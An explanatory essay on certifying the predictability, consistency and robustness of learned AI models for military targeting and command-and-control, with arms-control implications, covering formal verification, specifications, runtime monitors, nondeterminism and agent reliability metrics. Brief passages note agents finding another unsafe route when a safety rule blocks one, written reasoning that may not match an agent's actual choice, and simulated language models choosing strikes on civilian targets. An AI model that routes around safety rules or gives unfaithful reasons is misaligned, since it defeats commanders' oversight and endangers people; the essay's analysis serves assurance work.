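# Certifying the predictability and consistency of learned AI models, and what this means for military confidence-building and arms control

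## What it means to certify a learned model

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules written by hand. Most learned models in use today are neural networks. Armed forces use learned models to find vehicles and missiles in satellite and drone images, to summarise intelligence and, increasingly, to propose plans to commanders. Certifying such a model means making an explicit claim about how it will behave, and giving the evidence for that claim and the assumptions the evidence depends on. Engineers have long done this for flight software and reactor controls, but it is harder to do for learned models, partly because of how they work.

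A network that looks for missiles in photographs receives each picture as a list of numbers. For a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, the list x holds 10,000 brightness values. The first layer of the network multiplies x by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and replaces every negative result with zero:

h = max(0, Wx + b)

The next layer does the same to h with its own weights, and so on until the last layer produces one score for each possible label, such as "missile" or "truck". A final step rescales the scores to add up to one, and people commonly read the largest as the network's confidence in its answer. The weights and offsets are the model's parameters. A first layer with 500 outputs already has five million weights.

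A training program sets these values, rather than a person choosing them one by one. The developers start from random values, run the network on images whose labels they know, and measure the error with a loss function L, which is large when the right label gets a low score. Calculus gives the direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss. The program moves all the parameters, together written θ, a small step in that direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η controls the step size, and repeats this many thousands of times. The resulting parameters do well on the training images, but the developers still have to find out how well they do on other images.

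Conventional software is easier to inspect than a learned model. If a launcher must not fire while its safety switch is on, an inspector can find the line of code that tests the switch and check that every route to the firing command passes through it. Reading the code also reduces the number of tests needed. Where a line compares a speed with a limit, one test just below the limit and one just above it can stand for all the other speeds. A learned model that recognises missiles has no line of code that defines a missile. Its code consists of multiplications and additions that would be the same if it recognised cats, and everything specific to missiles is spread across the parameters. Testers cannot try every input either, because a 100-by-100 image with 256 shades of grey can take about 10^24,082 forms.

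*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Defense Department's AI office and two research organisations, traces part of the Pentagon's difficulty to this difference. The Pentagon's testing and safety processes were developed around deterministic software and hardware, whereas small changes to a network's input may change its output chaotically, and usually no formal theory guarantees its behaviour. The contrast can be overstated, because large conventional programs cannot be tested exhaustively either, and a network with frozen parameters is deterministic apart from small rounding effects. But an inspector of a network has no direct way to tell which untested inputs a given test represents.

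### Consistency, robustness and predictability

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test of an experimental target recogniser that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. The recogniser performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, Simpson said, its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence stood at 90%. This is an official's recollection of one test, with round numbers, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, it doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. The case still helps to separate three properties that people often confuse.

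*Consistency* means giving the same result when run again under the same conditions. A consistent image recogniser that labels a photograph "missile" will give it the same label when shown it again. *Robustness* means continuing to behave acceptably when inputs or conditions change, such as when the camera moves from an oblique to a vertical view. *Predictability* is how well people, or the system itself, can tell in advance how it will behave and when it will fail. If the recogniser reports 90% confidence on a batch of images and labels about nine in ten of them correctly, users can use its confidence to judge how likely it is to be wrong.

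In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) arrived at much the same properties by comparing practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control. They add safety, meaning a limit on how bad the consequences of a failure can be, and define numerical metrics for each property. They also stress that capability doesn't guarantee any of these properties, and that a weaker system can be very reliable within its limits.

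The properties are also independent of one another. Simpson's recogniser, if its parameters were frozen, was consistent because it would have repeated its mistakes exactly, but it was not robust, and its confidence scores gave no warning of its errors. A recogniser that added random noise to each image before labelling it could be robust without being consistent or predictable. It might label 85% of images correctly from every angle but get a different 15% wrong on each run, while always reporting 99% confidence. A third recogniser could be predictable without being consistent or robust. Its answers might change between runs and its accuracy might fall to 25% under a vertical view, but if it reported 25% confidence when that happened, an analyst would know to ignore it.

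### What "predictable" can mean

The noisy recogniser's accuracy over the next thousand images is easy to forecast, but its answer on the next image is not, so whether it counts as unpredictable depends on who is predicting what.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), states the requirement plainly: AI "should do what we expect it to do". We can have expectations about a system's average behaviour or about a single act, and the military literature uses the word for both. This roughly matches UNIDIR's distinction between technical and operational predictability. A laboratory wants to know whether a system will perform in the field as it did in testing, while a soldier wants to know what it will do now.

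*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated international crises in which language models, since superseded, chose the military actions. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Those averages would help a defence ministry choose between the two models if real use resembled the simulations, but they would not help an officer judge whether the next target on the list is civilian.

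Whether an operator can anticipate a particular case depends on what they have learned about the system. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives two examples. If testing has shown that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people, and testing never produced that error, soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor until the shooting is over. Holland Michel, quoted in a UNIDIR press release on a later report, called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" and "known unknowns", meaning that people can be sure failures will occur without being able to list them.

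Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which people can say what a system will do, and they apply it to correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones. The test is whether people could foresee the outcome at the time of deployment. A recogniser that picks out a decommissioned missile on a museum forecourt has made no mistake by its own standard, but the result may still be one that nobody foresaw or wanted. Similarly, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2019), in a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, attributed the unpredictable consequences of such weapons to the user's uncertainty about the specific target and the timing of the attack. The user can still face that uncertainty when a weapon works exactly as its designers intended.

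Predictability can also mean that the system itself can recognise when it is likely to fail, which is the question Rabanser and colleagues ask. If its confidence tracks its accuracy, a commander can set a threshold, say 80%, and send everything below it to a human analyst. That rule would have failed badly in Simpson's test, where the recogniser's confidence was around 90% but three answers in four were wrong. Most of the images would presumably have passed the threshold. An engineer might have predicted the failure better, since knowing that the training data came from one oblique view gave good reason to expect trouble with images taken from above, whatever confidence the recogniser reported.

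A rule that military AI must be "predictable" could therefore require a stable error rate, a well-informed operator or trustworthy confidence scores, and a system could meet any one of these requirements while failing the others. *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's announcement of Holland Michel's 2020 study, said it was also unclear how anyone could measure or enforce a threshold for predictability. More predictability is not always better, since people often use generative AI because its outputs are original, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out.

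### The forms a certificate can take

Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". The last condition matters because a certificate holds only within an operating envelope, the declared range of conditions for which its issuer vouches. Within that range, the claim can be a proof, a bound on the failure rate or a guarantee of intervention.

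A proof shows that for every input x in a set S, the model's output f(x) satisfies a stated property. In the usual example for images, S contains every image that differs from one photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and the property is that the label stays the same. Researchers call this local robustness. If the photograph has 10,000 pixels and each can change by up to two shades of grey either way, S can contain about 10^6,990 images. A valid proof rules out an error on every one of them, which no amount of testing could do. For military use the set is still tiny, because moving the camera overhead changes most pixels by far more than two shades. Simpson's recogniser might have had such a proof for each of its oblique training images and still failed the vertical test.

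A bound on the failure rate limits how often a model fails, without guaranteeing its output on any particular input. It states that the probability of failure is at most p, with confidence 1 − δ. For a recogniser, it might state with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a hundred images from a stated source will get the wrong label. The 95% refers to the method of calculation, which yields a false bound at most one time in twenty, and not to the recogniser's accuracy or the confidence score attached to an image. At 10,000 images a day, an error rate just under one in a hundred still means nearly 100 wrong labels daily, and the bound does not identify them. The acceptable value of p varies enormously with the stakes. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The bound also applies only to the source of images that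 was sampled, so one calculated for an oblique sensor no longer applies if the sensor is replaced with a vertical one.

The remaining form of certificate applies to a runtime monitor rather than to the network itself. A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a system in use and can warn, block or hand over control. The certificate guarantees that whenever condition c occurs, the monitor will intervene within time t. A monitor for the missile recogniser could read the camera's angle and send an analyst every image taken from an angle outside the range of the training data. A programmer could write that rule in a few lines of ordinary code that an inspector could trace, and it would have caught the vertical images in Simpson's test. It would miss a well-made decoy photographed from a familiar angle. The guarantee is also useful only if the fallback is workable. An analyst can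 take over a photograph at leisure, but a weapon already in flight may leave no time for anyone to take over.

### Model, agent and deployed system

A certificate must also specify what it covers, and "the AI" is too vague. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three nested levels. The model interprets, reasons and chooses actions. An agent is a model with memory, tools and a control loop that let it take a series of actions towards a goal. The deployed system includes the agents, the people who work with them and the organisation around them.

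This distinction now matters in practice. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, and it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Suppose a similar agent uses the missile recogniser as a tool. It decides which sensor to query, runs the recogniser on the image, stores the result and drafts a recommendation. A bound on the recogniser's error rate does not cover the choice of sensor or a stale entry in the agent's memory. Small error rates also add up along a trajectory, the whole sequence of steps that the agent takes. If each of 50 steps succeeded 99% of the time and the steps were independent, the whole sequence would succeed only about 60% of the time. In practice the steps are not independent, because each output becomes the next input,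 and Richard and colleagues warn that figures for single outputs do not carry over to chains. An agent that keeps its memory between sessions may also behave differently next week, even though nobody has declared a change to it.

Deploying a system also changes the role of the people who work with it. An agent that picks its own sources makes part of a decision that staff used to make, often without anyone having chosen to hand it over. Agents that delegate work to other agents also shorten the time between a failure and its consequences. Tests on the model alone, or on a single agent, cannot reveal these effects.

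### Confidence-building measures and arms control

A rival state encounters only the deployed system, from the outside and perhaps during a crisis. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023), another UNIDIR study, describes how a lack of robustness could cause a malfunction, which could then lead to miscalculation and escalation between states. Governments have two established kinds of instrument for such dangers.

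Confidence-building measures are steps, usually voluntary, that states take to reduce the risk of misreading one another. Puscas calls them flexible tools for reducing ambiguity and mistrust or preventing escalation. Past measures have included exchanges of information, limits on military activity and arrangements for checking one another's conduct. A group of government experts that reported to the UN General Assembly in 2013 described such measures for outer space as ways to reduce misunderstanding, mistrust and miscalculation.

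Arms control goes further and restricts the weapons themselves. In a binding treaty or a political commitment, states agree on which kinds they may develop or hold, in what numbers, and where and how they may use them. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards, 2020) treats arms control as one tool for governing the development, spread and military use of AI. Many arms control agreements depend on treaty verification, which means checking that another state keeps its word, for example by counting its missile silos from a satellite. This differs from technical verification, such as proving that a network gives the same label to every image in a set, because the people who do technical verification normally have direct access to the network.

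## Why the required behaviour is hard to write down

Every form of certificate needs a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do and over which inputs. A proof needs a property to prove, a bound on the failure rate needs a definition of failure, and a runtime monitor needs a condition to check. Engineers can write the specification for a few learned models in a page of inequalities, but nobody knows how to write one for most of the tasks that armed forces want to give to learned models.

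### Collision avoidance: a case that works

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early method for proving properties of neural networks, used these networks as its main test.

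Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers divided the time into steps and trained one network for each combination of time step and previous advice, so each network takes the other five quantities as inputs. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right.

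Because the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can describe a situation by setting limits on numbers. One property says that if the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a threshold:

if ρ ≥ d, v_own ≥ s₁ and v_int ≤ s₂, then y_clear ≤ c

Here ρ is the distance, v_own and v_int are the two speeds, y_clear is the score, and d, s₁, s₂ and c are fixed numbers. Another property requires the network to advise "strong right" if an intruder is near and approaching from the left, which means that the score for "strong right" must be lower than the other four. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) describes all ten properties as combining limits on the inputs with linear constraints on the outputs.

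Even here, one of the rules was doubtful. It said that with a distant, slow intruder, "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score of the five. The researchers found that 35 networks broke this rule in some encounters, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. That explanation may well be right, but an outside inspector would want to know whether the engineers dropped the rule because it was wrong or because the networks had failed it, and the proof method can't show which.

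### Recognising a surrender

Now consider a recogniser that must pick out soldiers who are surrendering. The laws of war protect a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, so the requirement already exists in words. As a formal property it would be:

for every image x in S, f(x) = "surrendering"

where S is the set of all images that show a surrendering soldier. The difficulty is in S, because nobody has a formula that picks out the lists of brightness values that show a surrender. Adding a rule such as "hands above the head" doesn't help, because hands and heads have no formula either. The rule would also be wrong, since a soldier climbing a wall may raise both hands and a wounded soldier may surrender without raising either. If engineers did have a formula for S, they could run it directly on the image and would have no need for a learned model.

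"Civilian vehicle" and "hostile intent" are also hard to define. People learn to apply such terms from examples and argue over borderline cases. Developers train networks on examples largely because the definitions are hard to write down.

### Local robustness as a substitute

Researchers usually get round this by specifying something else. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between programs that prove properties of networks. Each specification in the contest has a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. For image recognisers, a standard choice is local robustness around a photograph x₀ with a tolerance ε:

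if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every label j other than c

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the altered image, f_j is the network's score for label j, and c is the label of the original photograph. The precondition sets an upper and a lower limit for each pixel, so the specification again consists of inequalities like those for ACAS Xu. It can be written without defining a surrendering soldier, because someone decides what one photograph shows and the testers assume that changes too small to notice will not alter that. This property is useful because attackers can sometimes change a network's answer with alterations that a person would not see.

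This specification leaves out a lot, including whether the original answer was right. If c is the network's own answer, a network that labels every image "not surrendering" passes for every photograph and every value of ε. Testers can avoid this by taking c from a human label, but then they can write the specification only for photographs that someone has labelled.

Distance in pixels is also a poor measure of a change in meaning. Thin fog might brighten most of a photograph by 30 shades of grey without changing what the soldier is doing, so a tolerance of two shades would exclude it. If the testers raise ε to 30 to include the fog, and the soldier's raised arms are only 25 shades darker than the sky behind them, the larger box also contains an image in which the arms have vanished. The specification would then require the network to report a surrender that the picture no longer shows. Widening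 the box therefore makes the specification wrong and the proof harder. Camouflage causes a similar problem, because paint and netting can change thousands of pixels by large amounts without changing the fact that the object is a tank.

Most photographs the network will process in use also lie outside every box. Even the next frame from the same camera would often fall outside, because the soldier or the camera will have moved.

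Testers can't solve this problem by requiring local robustness around every possible image. A series of changes, each no larger than ε, can turn a picture of a surrendering soldier into one of an attacking soldier. If no change of that size may alter the label, both pictures must get the same label, and so must every other picture. A useful recogniser has to change its answer somewhere, and local robustness doesn't specify where.

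### Boxes around sentences

The safeNLP benchmark, also part of the competition, makes a similar substitution for text. Language software can convert a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The specification puts a box around a sentence's embedding to stand for the many ways someone might rephrase the sentence, and requires the network to give the same label throughout the box.

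This works only if paraphrases fall inside the box and sentences with other meanings fall outside it. "We are laying down our weapons" and "We are not laying down our weapons" differ by one word, and an embedding may well place them close together. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested whether edits that change a text's meaning move it further in embedding space than edits that preserve it. The meaning-changing edits moved the text further in 98% to 100% of cases for long paragraphs, but in only 20% to 30% for short adversarial questions. Battlefield messages are often short too, although Koomullil did not test any. If the same pattern holds for them, a box large enough to hold the paraphrases of an offer to surrender might also hold a refusal.

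### Translating requirements into a formal language

Commanders and lawyers state their requirements in words, so another approach is to have a language model translate those words into a formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents, and concluded that specification was the bottleneck. Its main evidence was that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from natural language into a planning language described the same task as the original text.

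Those figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The planning language, PDDL, describes a task by listing its objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. A separate file lists the permitted actions. The benchmark's tasks were simple, such as stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. An algorithm checked whether each translation described the same task as a reference version. Of the translations OpenAI's GPT-4o produced, a planning program could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. The best model with extra training on the task reached 34.2%.

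A planner can solve a problem that doesn't correctly represent the order it was translated from. If the translation leaves out "keep the bridge intact", the planner may return a valid plan that destroys the bridge. A verification program that checks the plan against the same translation will miss the omission, and Dantas and colleagues warn that such a result gives false assurance.

The percentages are out of date. Many of the errors in 2024 were failures to follow the supplied file, such as adding object categories it didn't use. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), Rosa, Santos and colleagues gave about 60 problems from the same benchmark to the newer models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and 93% to 100% of the translations were semantically correct. On problems involving quantities or durations, only 7% to 25% of translations matched the reference exactly,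 but a mismatch was not always an error. The models also had an easier task than a military planner would give them, because the text was fairly formal and the researchers supplied a correct list of actions.

Better translation doesn't help when the formal language has no way to express the requirement. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of their company, more than half written by people with no experience of modelling in PDDL. Half of the goals were deliberately impossible to express with the available vocabulary. Six models from 2025 responded correctly to 92% to 96% of the goals, but each produced a formal goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible ones. The order "Secure the crossing without provoking the other side" would probably be inexpressible too, because someone first has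 to decide what counts as provocation. If a model translates the order anyway, the result contains a definition of provocation that the commander did not choose and may not notice.

Writing complete specifications is slow work for people as well. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, wrote them for 164 short programming exercises. In one exercise, the program must sort every third item in a list and leave the rest alone. Its specification has three conditions: the output contains the same items as the input, the items in the other positions stay where they were, and the items in every third position are in ascending order. Without the first condition, a program that put a zero in every third position would pass.

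Researchers with years of experience needed several person-weeks to write and review all 164 specifications. The best language model they tested scored 28.05%, but this is weak evidence of how well models write specifications, because even the experts' specifications passed the first part of the checks only 30.49% of the time. The difficulty of automating the proofs probably lowered both results. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who worked mainly on formal methods for about twelve years, disputes an older claim that writing specifications takes only easy mathematics. And everyone agrees on what the right answer is when the task is sorting a list.

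### The oracle problem

Testing raises a similar difficulty, because the tester needs an oracle, which is a way of judging the system's output that doesn't depend on the system itself. The original lookup table can serve as an oracle for the ACAS Xu networks, and human labels can do so for photographs. When no independent standard exists, testers face the oracle problem, which Donaldson sees as a link between random testing and formal methods. A tester who can't tell a right output from a wrong one will also struggle to write a rule that separates them.

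Richard and colleagues describe a case from command and control in which an agent coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities as the situation changes. Suppose a commander orders a brigade to secure a river crossing and give lower priority to a road to the north. Overnight, the agent moves engineers and a reconnaissance drone from the crossing to the road. It may have responded to a new report of an enemy column on the road, as the commander would have wanted. Or it may have interpreted "secure the crossing" as protecting every route that leads there, which the commander never intended. The engineers receive the same instruction in both cases. Units further down the chain then adjust their own work to fit, so the commander may find it hard to tell which assumptions the whole plan now depends on.

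A tester who sees only the new priorities can't mark them right or wrong. The agent's trajectory provides more evidence. If the agent never opened the report about the enemy column, that report can't be why it changed the priorities. If it did open the report, it may still have changed them because it misread the order. The agent's written reasons might show which happened, but they may not match what led to its choice.

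Some testers use a second language model to judge the trajectory, but that model's judgments need checking too. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Rosa and colleagues used a model to judge whether translations were faithful to the text, but agreed with only 13 of the 24 verdicts they checked by hand. That judge was a small, older model, and newer ones may do better, but testers would need an independent standard to find out.

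The commander could act as the oracle and say which change was justified. This works for a few cases, but a large test suite needs stored answers, and each answer would record one officer's judgement of one situation. Officers may disagree, or change their minds when they see the result, much as the engineers' view of the ACAS Xu rule changed. These problems are worst in ambiguous situations, where the agent's judgement matters most. Where experienced officers agree, their answers still give testers a usable standard.

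### Specifying narrow properties instead

A common reply is that nobody needs to specify good judgement in full. Engineers can instead write down a few things that the system must never do, and check those. Another example from Richard and colleagues shows how this could work. An agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes to reassign the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins, which would leave the attacking force exposed. A test method that groups similar actions would put both under "unit reassignment" and might try only the harmless one. A simple rule can tell them apart:

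if unit u is screening the main attack and the attack begins within two hours, then reassigning u requires the commander's approval

The two-hour limit is only an example, but the rule has the same advantage as the ACAS Xu properties, because it refers to a unit's role, a time and an approval, which the system can store as definite values. Ordinary software can check the rule before any order goes out, without judging whether the agent's plan is wise. The check would catch the reassignment whether the agent had good reasons for it or had misread the commander's intent.

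Satisfying such a rule doesn't show that the agent does its job well, since an agent that never reassigned anyone would also satisfy it. The rule also depends on accurate records. If the plan describes the screening force only in prose, a language model may have to work out which unit that is, and if the model gets it wrong, the rule will apply to the wrong unit. The rule also covers only the danger that its writers thought of, and agents sometimes find another unsafe route when a rule blocks the first one. For example, an agent could leave the unit in place but send its fuel elsewhere.

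Koomullil's experiments suggest how much a written list can miss. In one, an agent worked with files in a closed test environment, and a checker allowed an action only if it met preconditions written in advance. The checker stopped 67% of the unsafe actions introduced in the experiment, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden patterns, and it blocked no legitimate deletions or similar changes. The author could use the log of missed actions to find and add clauses that the preconditions lacked. But the setting was small and controlled, and a third of the unsafe actions still got through.

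Richard and colleagues favour using such rules to set the outer limits of what an agent may do, because a mission goal in ordinary language is too vague to prove anything about. Makers of automated cars similarly state the weather, road types and speeds a car is designed for. Military commanders find such a list harder to draw up, because an enemy will try to create conditions that are not on it.

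Koomullil distinguishes checking that an output meets a stated specification, which a computer can do, from checking that it is correct about the world, which would require a formal description of the world. Using only the first kind of check, engineers could prove that a weapon always follows a rule never to fire at anyone labelled "surrendering", but the proof would still hold if the recogniser had labelled a surrendering soldier as a combatant.

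## Measuring consistency and predictability across repeated runs

Repeated runs are useful for command-and-control tasks that have no oracle, because testers can check whether a system gives the same answer twice without knowing the right answer. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system that works through a long series of steps, each depending on the one before. Two military staffs give it the same problem and inputs and get different options, although neither staff has made a mistake.

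Suppose two staffs give the same system the same river-crossing problem. After 20 minutes, one receives a plan to cross at the northern bridge before dawn. The other waits an hour and receives a plan to ford the river further south the following night. Officers can judge each plan on its merits, but neither staff can tell from its own plan that the system might as easily have proposed the other. If the staffs command neighbouring units, each may wrongly assume that the other is working from the same plan. To judge the system itself, testers have to run it many times and measure how much the plans and the time taken to produce them vary.

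### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. At each position the network computes a score zᵢ for every token i it could write next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. T is the temperature, which the user can often set. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. At temperature zero the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

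In practice, a model run repeatedly at temperature zero often produces different outputs from the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that a Qwen3 model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, for Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

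The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,230. But if the computer adds the two fours first, 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and its software splits up long sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores at a busy hour than at a quiet one. This matters only when two tokens have nearly equal scores, but one changed token can alter all the text after it. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation. An older explanation was that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order,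 but Thinking Machines Lab found that the operations a language model normally uses give identical results when the whole batch is identical. The order of arithmetic also complicates mathematical proofs about networks.

Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a separate test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. That version also lets users fix the seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, so that outputs repeat even above temperature zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed isn't enough by itself, because the seed controls only the draws and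 the arithmetic can still vary.

A defence ministry that ran its own servers could therefore have repeatable outputs, but the two staffs would be sure of getting the same plan only if they typed exactly the same request and every database and sensor returned the same data. Repeatability can also hide variation that testers need to see. If the system would choose the northern bridge in 55% of runs with different seeds, a fixed seed makes it choose the same plan every time, and testers can't tell how close the choice was. Testers should vary the seed, although fixing it helps investigators who want to reconstruct a decision.

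### Scoring agreement between runs

Rabanser and colleagues begin with whether an agent succeeds or fails in the same way each time. The tester runs each of N tasks several times and records pₜ, the share of runs in which the agent solved task t. Outcome consistency is then

C_out = (1/N) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from one gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always solves or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time.

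Two agents each attempt the same ten tasks repeatedly. Agent A always solves eight of the tasks and never solves the other two. Agent B solves each task in 80% of its runs, which the table treats as independent.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of at least one success in five runs, averaged over tasks | 80% | 99.97% |
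| Chance of five successes in five runs, averaged over tasks | 80% | 33% |

A commander could use agent A safely by keeping it away from the two tasks it fails, which a few test runs would identify. Agent B is not dependable on any task. Average accuracy does not show this difference, and the chance of at least one success makes B look better than A. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) therefore recommends reporting how often a system succeeds in all of k attempts. If two staffs each run the agent once, the chance that one succeeds and the other fails is (1 − C_out)/2, where C_out is the consistency score. For agent B, this chance is 32%.

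B's score of 0.36 is the lowest possible for an agent with 80% accuracy. If the average success rate is a, outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)², and it reaches that minimum when every task has the same success rate. Very good and very bad agents therefore get fairly high scores even at the minimum. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the least accurate agent solved 16.7% of its tasks and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, mostly because it kept failing the same tasks. Another agent solved 66.5% but scored only 0.69.

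The number of runs also affects the score. An agent that succeeded or failed at random, like a tossed coin, should score 0, but with five runs per task it would average 0.2, because on some tasks it would get the same result four or five times by luck. A more serious problem affected the study's preprint, whose formula corrected for small samples but, as a side effect, gave a negative number for every task with mixed results. The researchers then raised those numbers to zero, so Agent B would have scored 0 instead of 0.36. Four readers reported the mistake, and the version published at the ICML conference in 2026 uses the formula above, so outcome-consistency figures quoted from the preprint are out of date.

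Two runs can both succeed and still take different routes, which matters to anyone who has to audit them. Rabanser and colleagues compare trajectories in two ways. The first measure compares only how often each type of action occurs. The second compares their order by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. Suppose an agent queries the radar, queries the drone, drafts a plan and checks the fuel in one run, but checks the fuel first in another and keeps the rest in the same order. The actions are the same, so the first measure gives 1. Moving the fuel check takes one deletion and one insertion in a sequence of four, so the second gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Checking the fuel after drafting the plan may be a serious fault, and only the second measure would detect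 the change.

Another score measures how much time, cost and computing effort vary across runs. The tester divides each resource's standard deviation by its mean, averages these ratios, and takes exp(−average). If one staff's plan takes 10 minutes and the other's takes 30, the ratio for time is 10/20 = 0.5, and the score from time alone is about 0.61.

### Rewording and confidence

Prompt robustness measures whether an agent still succeeds when someone words the same request differently. It is the accuracy on reworded instructions divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Because the ratio compares averages, it can miss changes on individual tasks. An agent that solved eight tasks with the original wording and eight after rewording would score 1 even if some of the solved tasks were different. Two military staffs who phrased the same order differently could therefore find that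 the agent succeeds for one and fails for the other, despite its score.

The remaining scores measure predictability, here meaning how well the system's confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. Calibration compares stated confidence with actual success. The tester groups tasks by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, averages the gaps weighted by group size, and subtracts the result from 1. The Air Force target recogniser that reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time would score about 0.35.

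An agent can be well calibrated and still give no warning of individual failures. Suppose an agent solves eight of ten tasks and reports 80% confidence on all ten. It is perfectly calibrated, but an officer can't tell from its confidence which two tasks it failed. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. If every success is paired with every failure, discrimination is the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5.

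The Brier score combines both qualities. In the form Rabanser and colleagues use, it is

P_brier = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence on task i and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 80% scores 0.84. If it instead reported 95% on its eight successes and 30% on its two failures, its calibration would fall from 1 to 0.90, but its Brier score would rise to 0.98. The second set of figures is much more useful, since an officer who checked everything below 50% would catch both failures.

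### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

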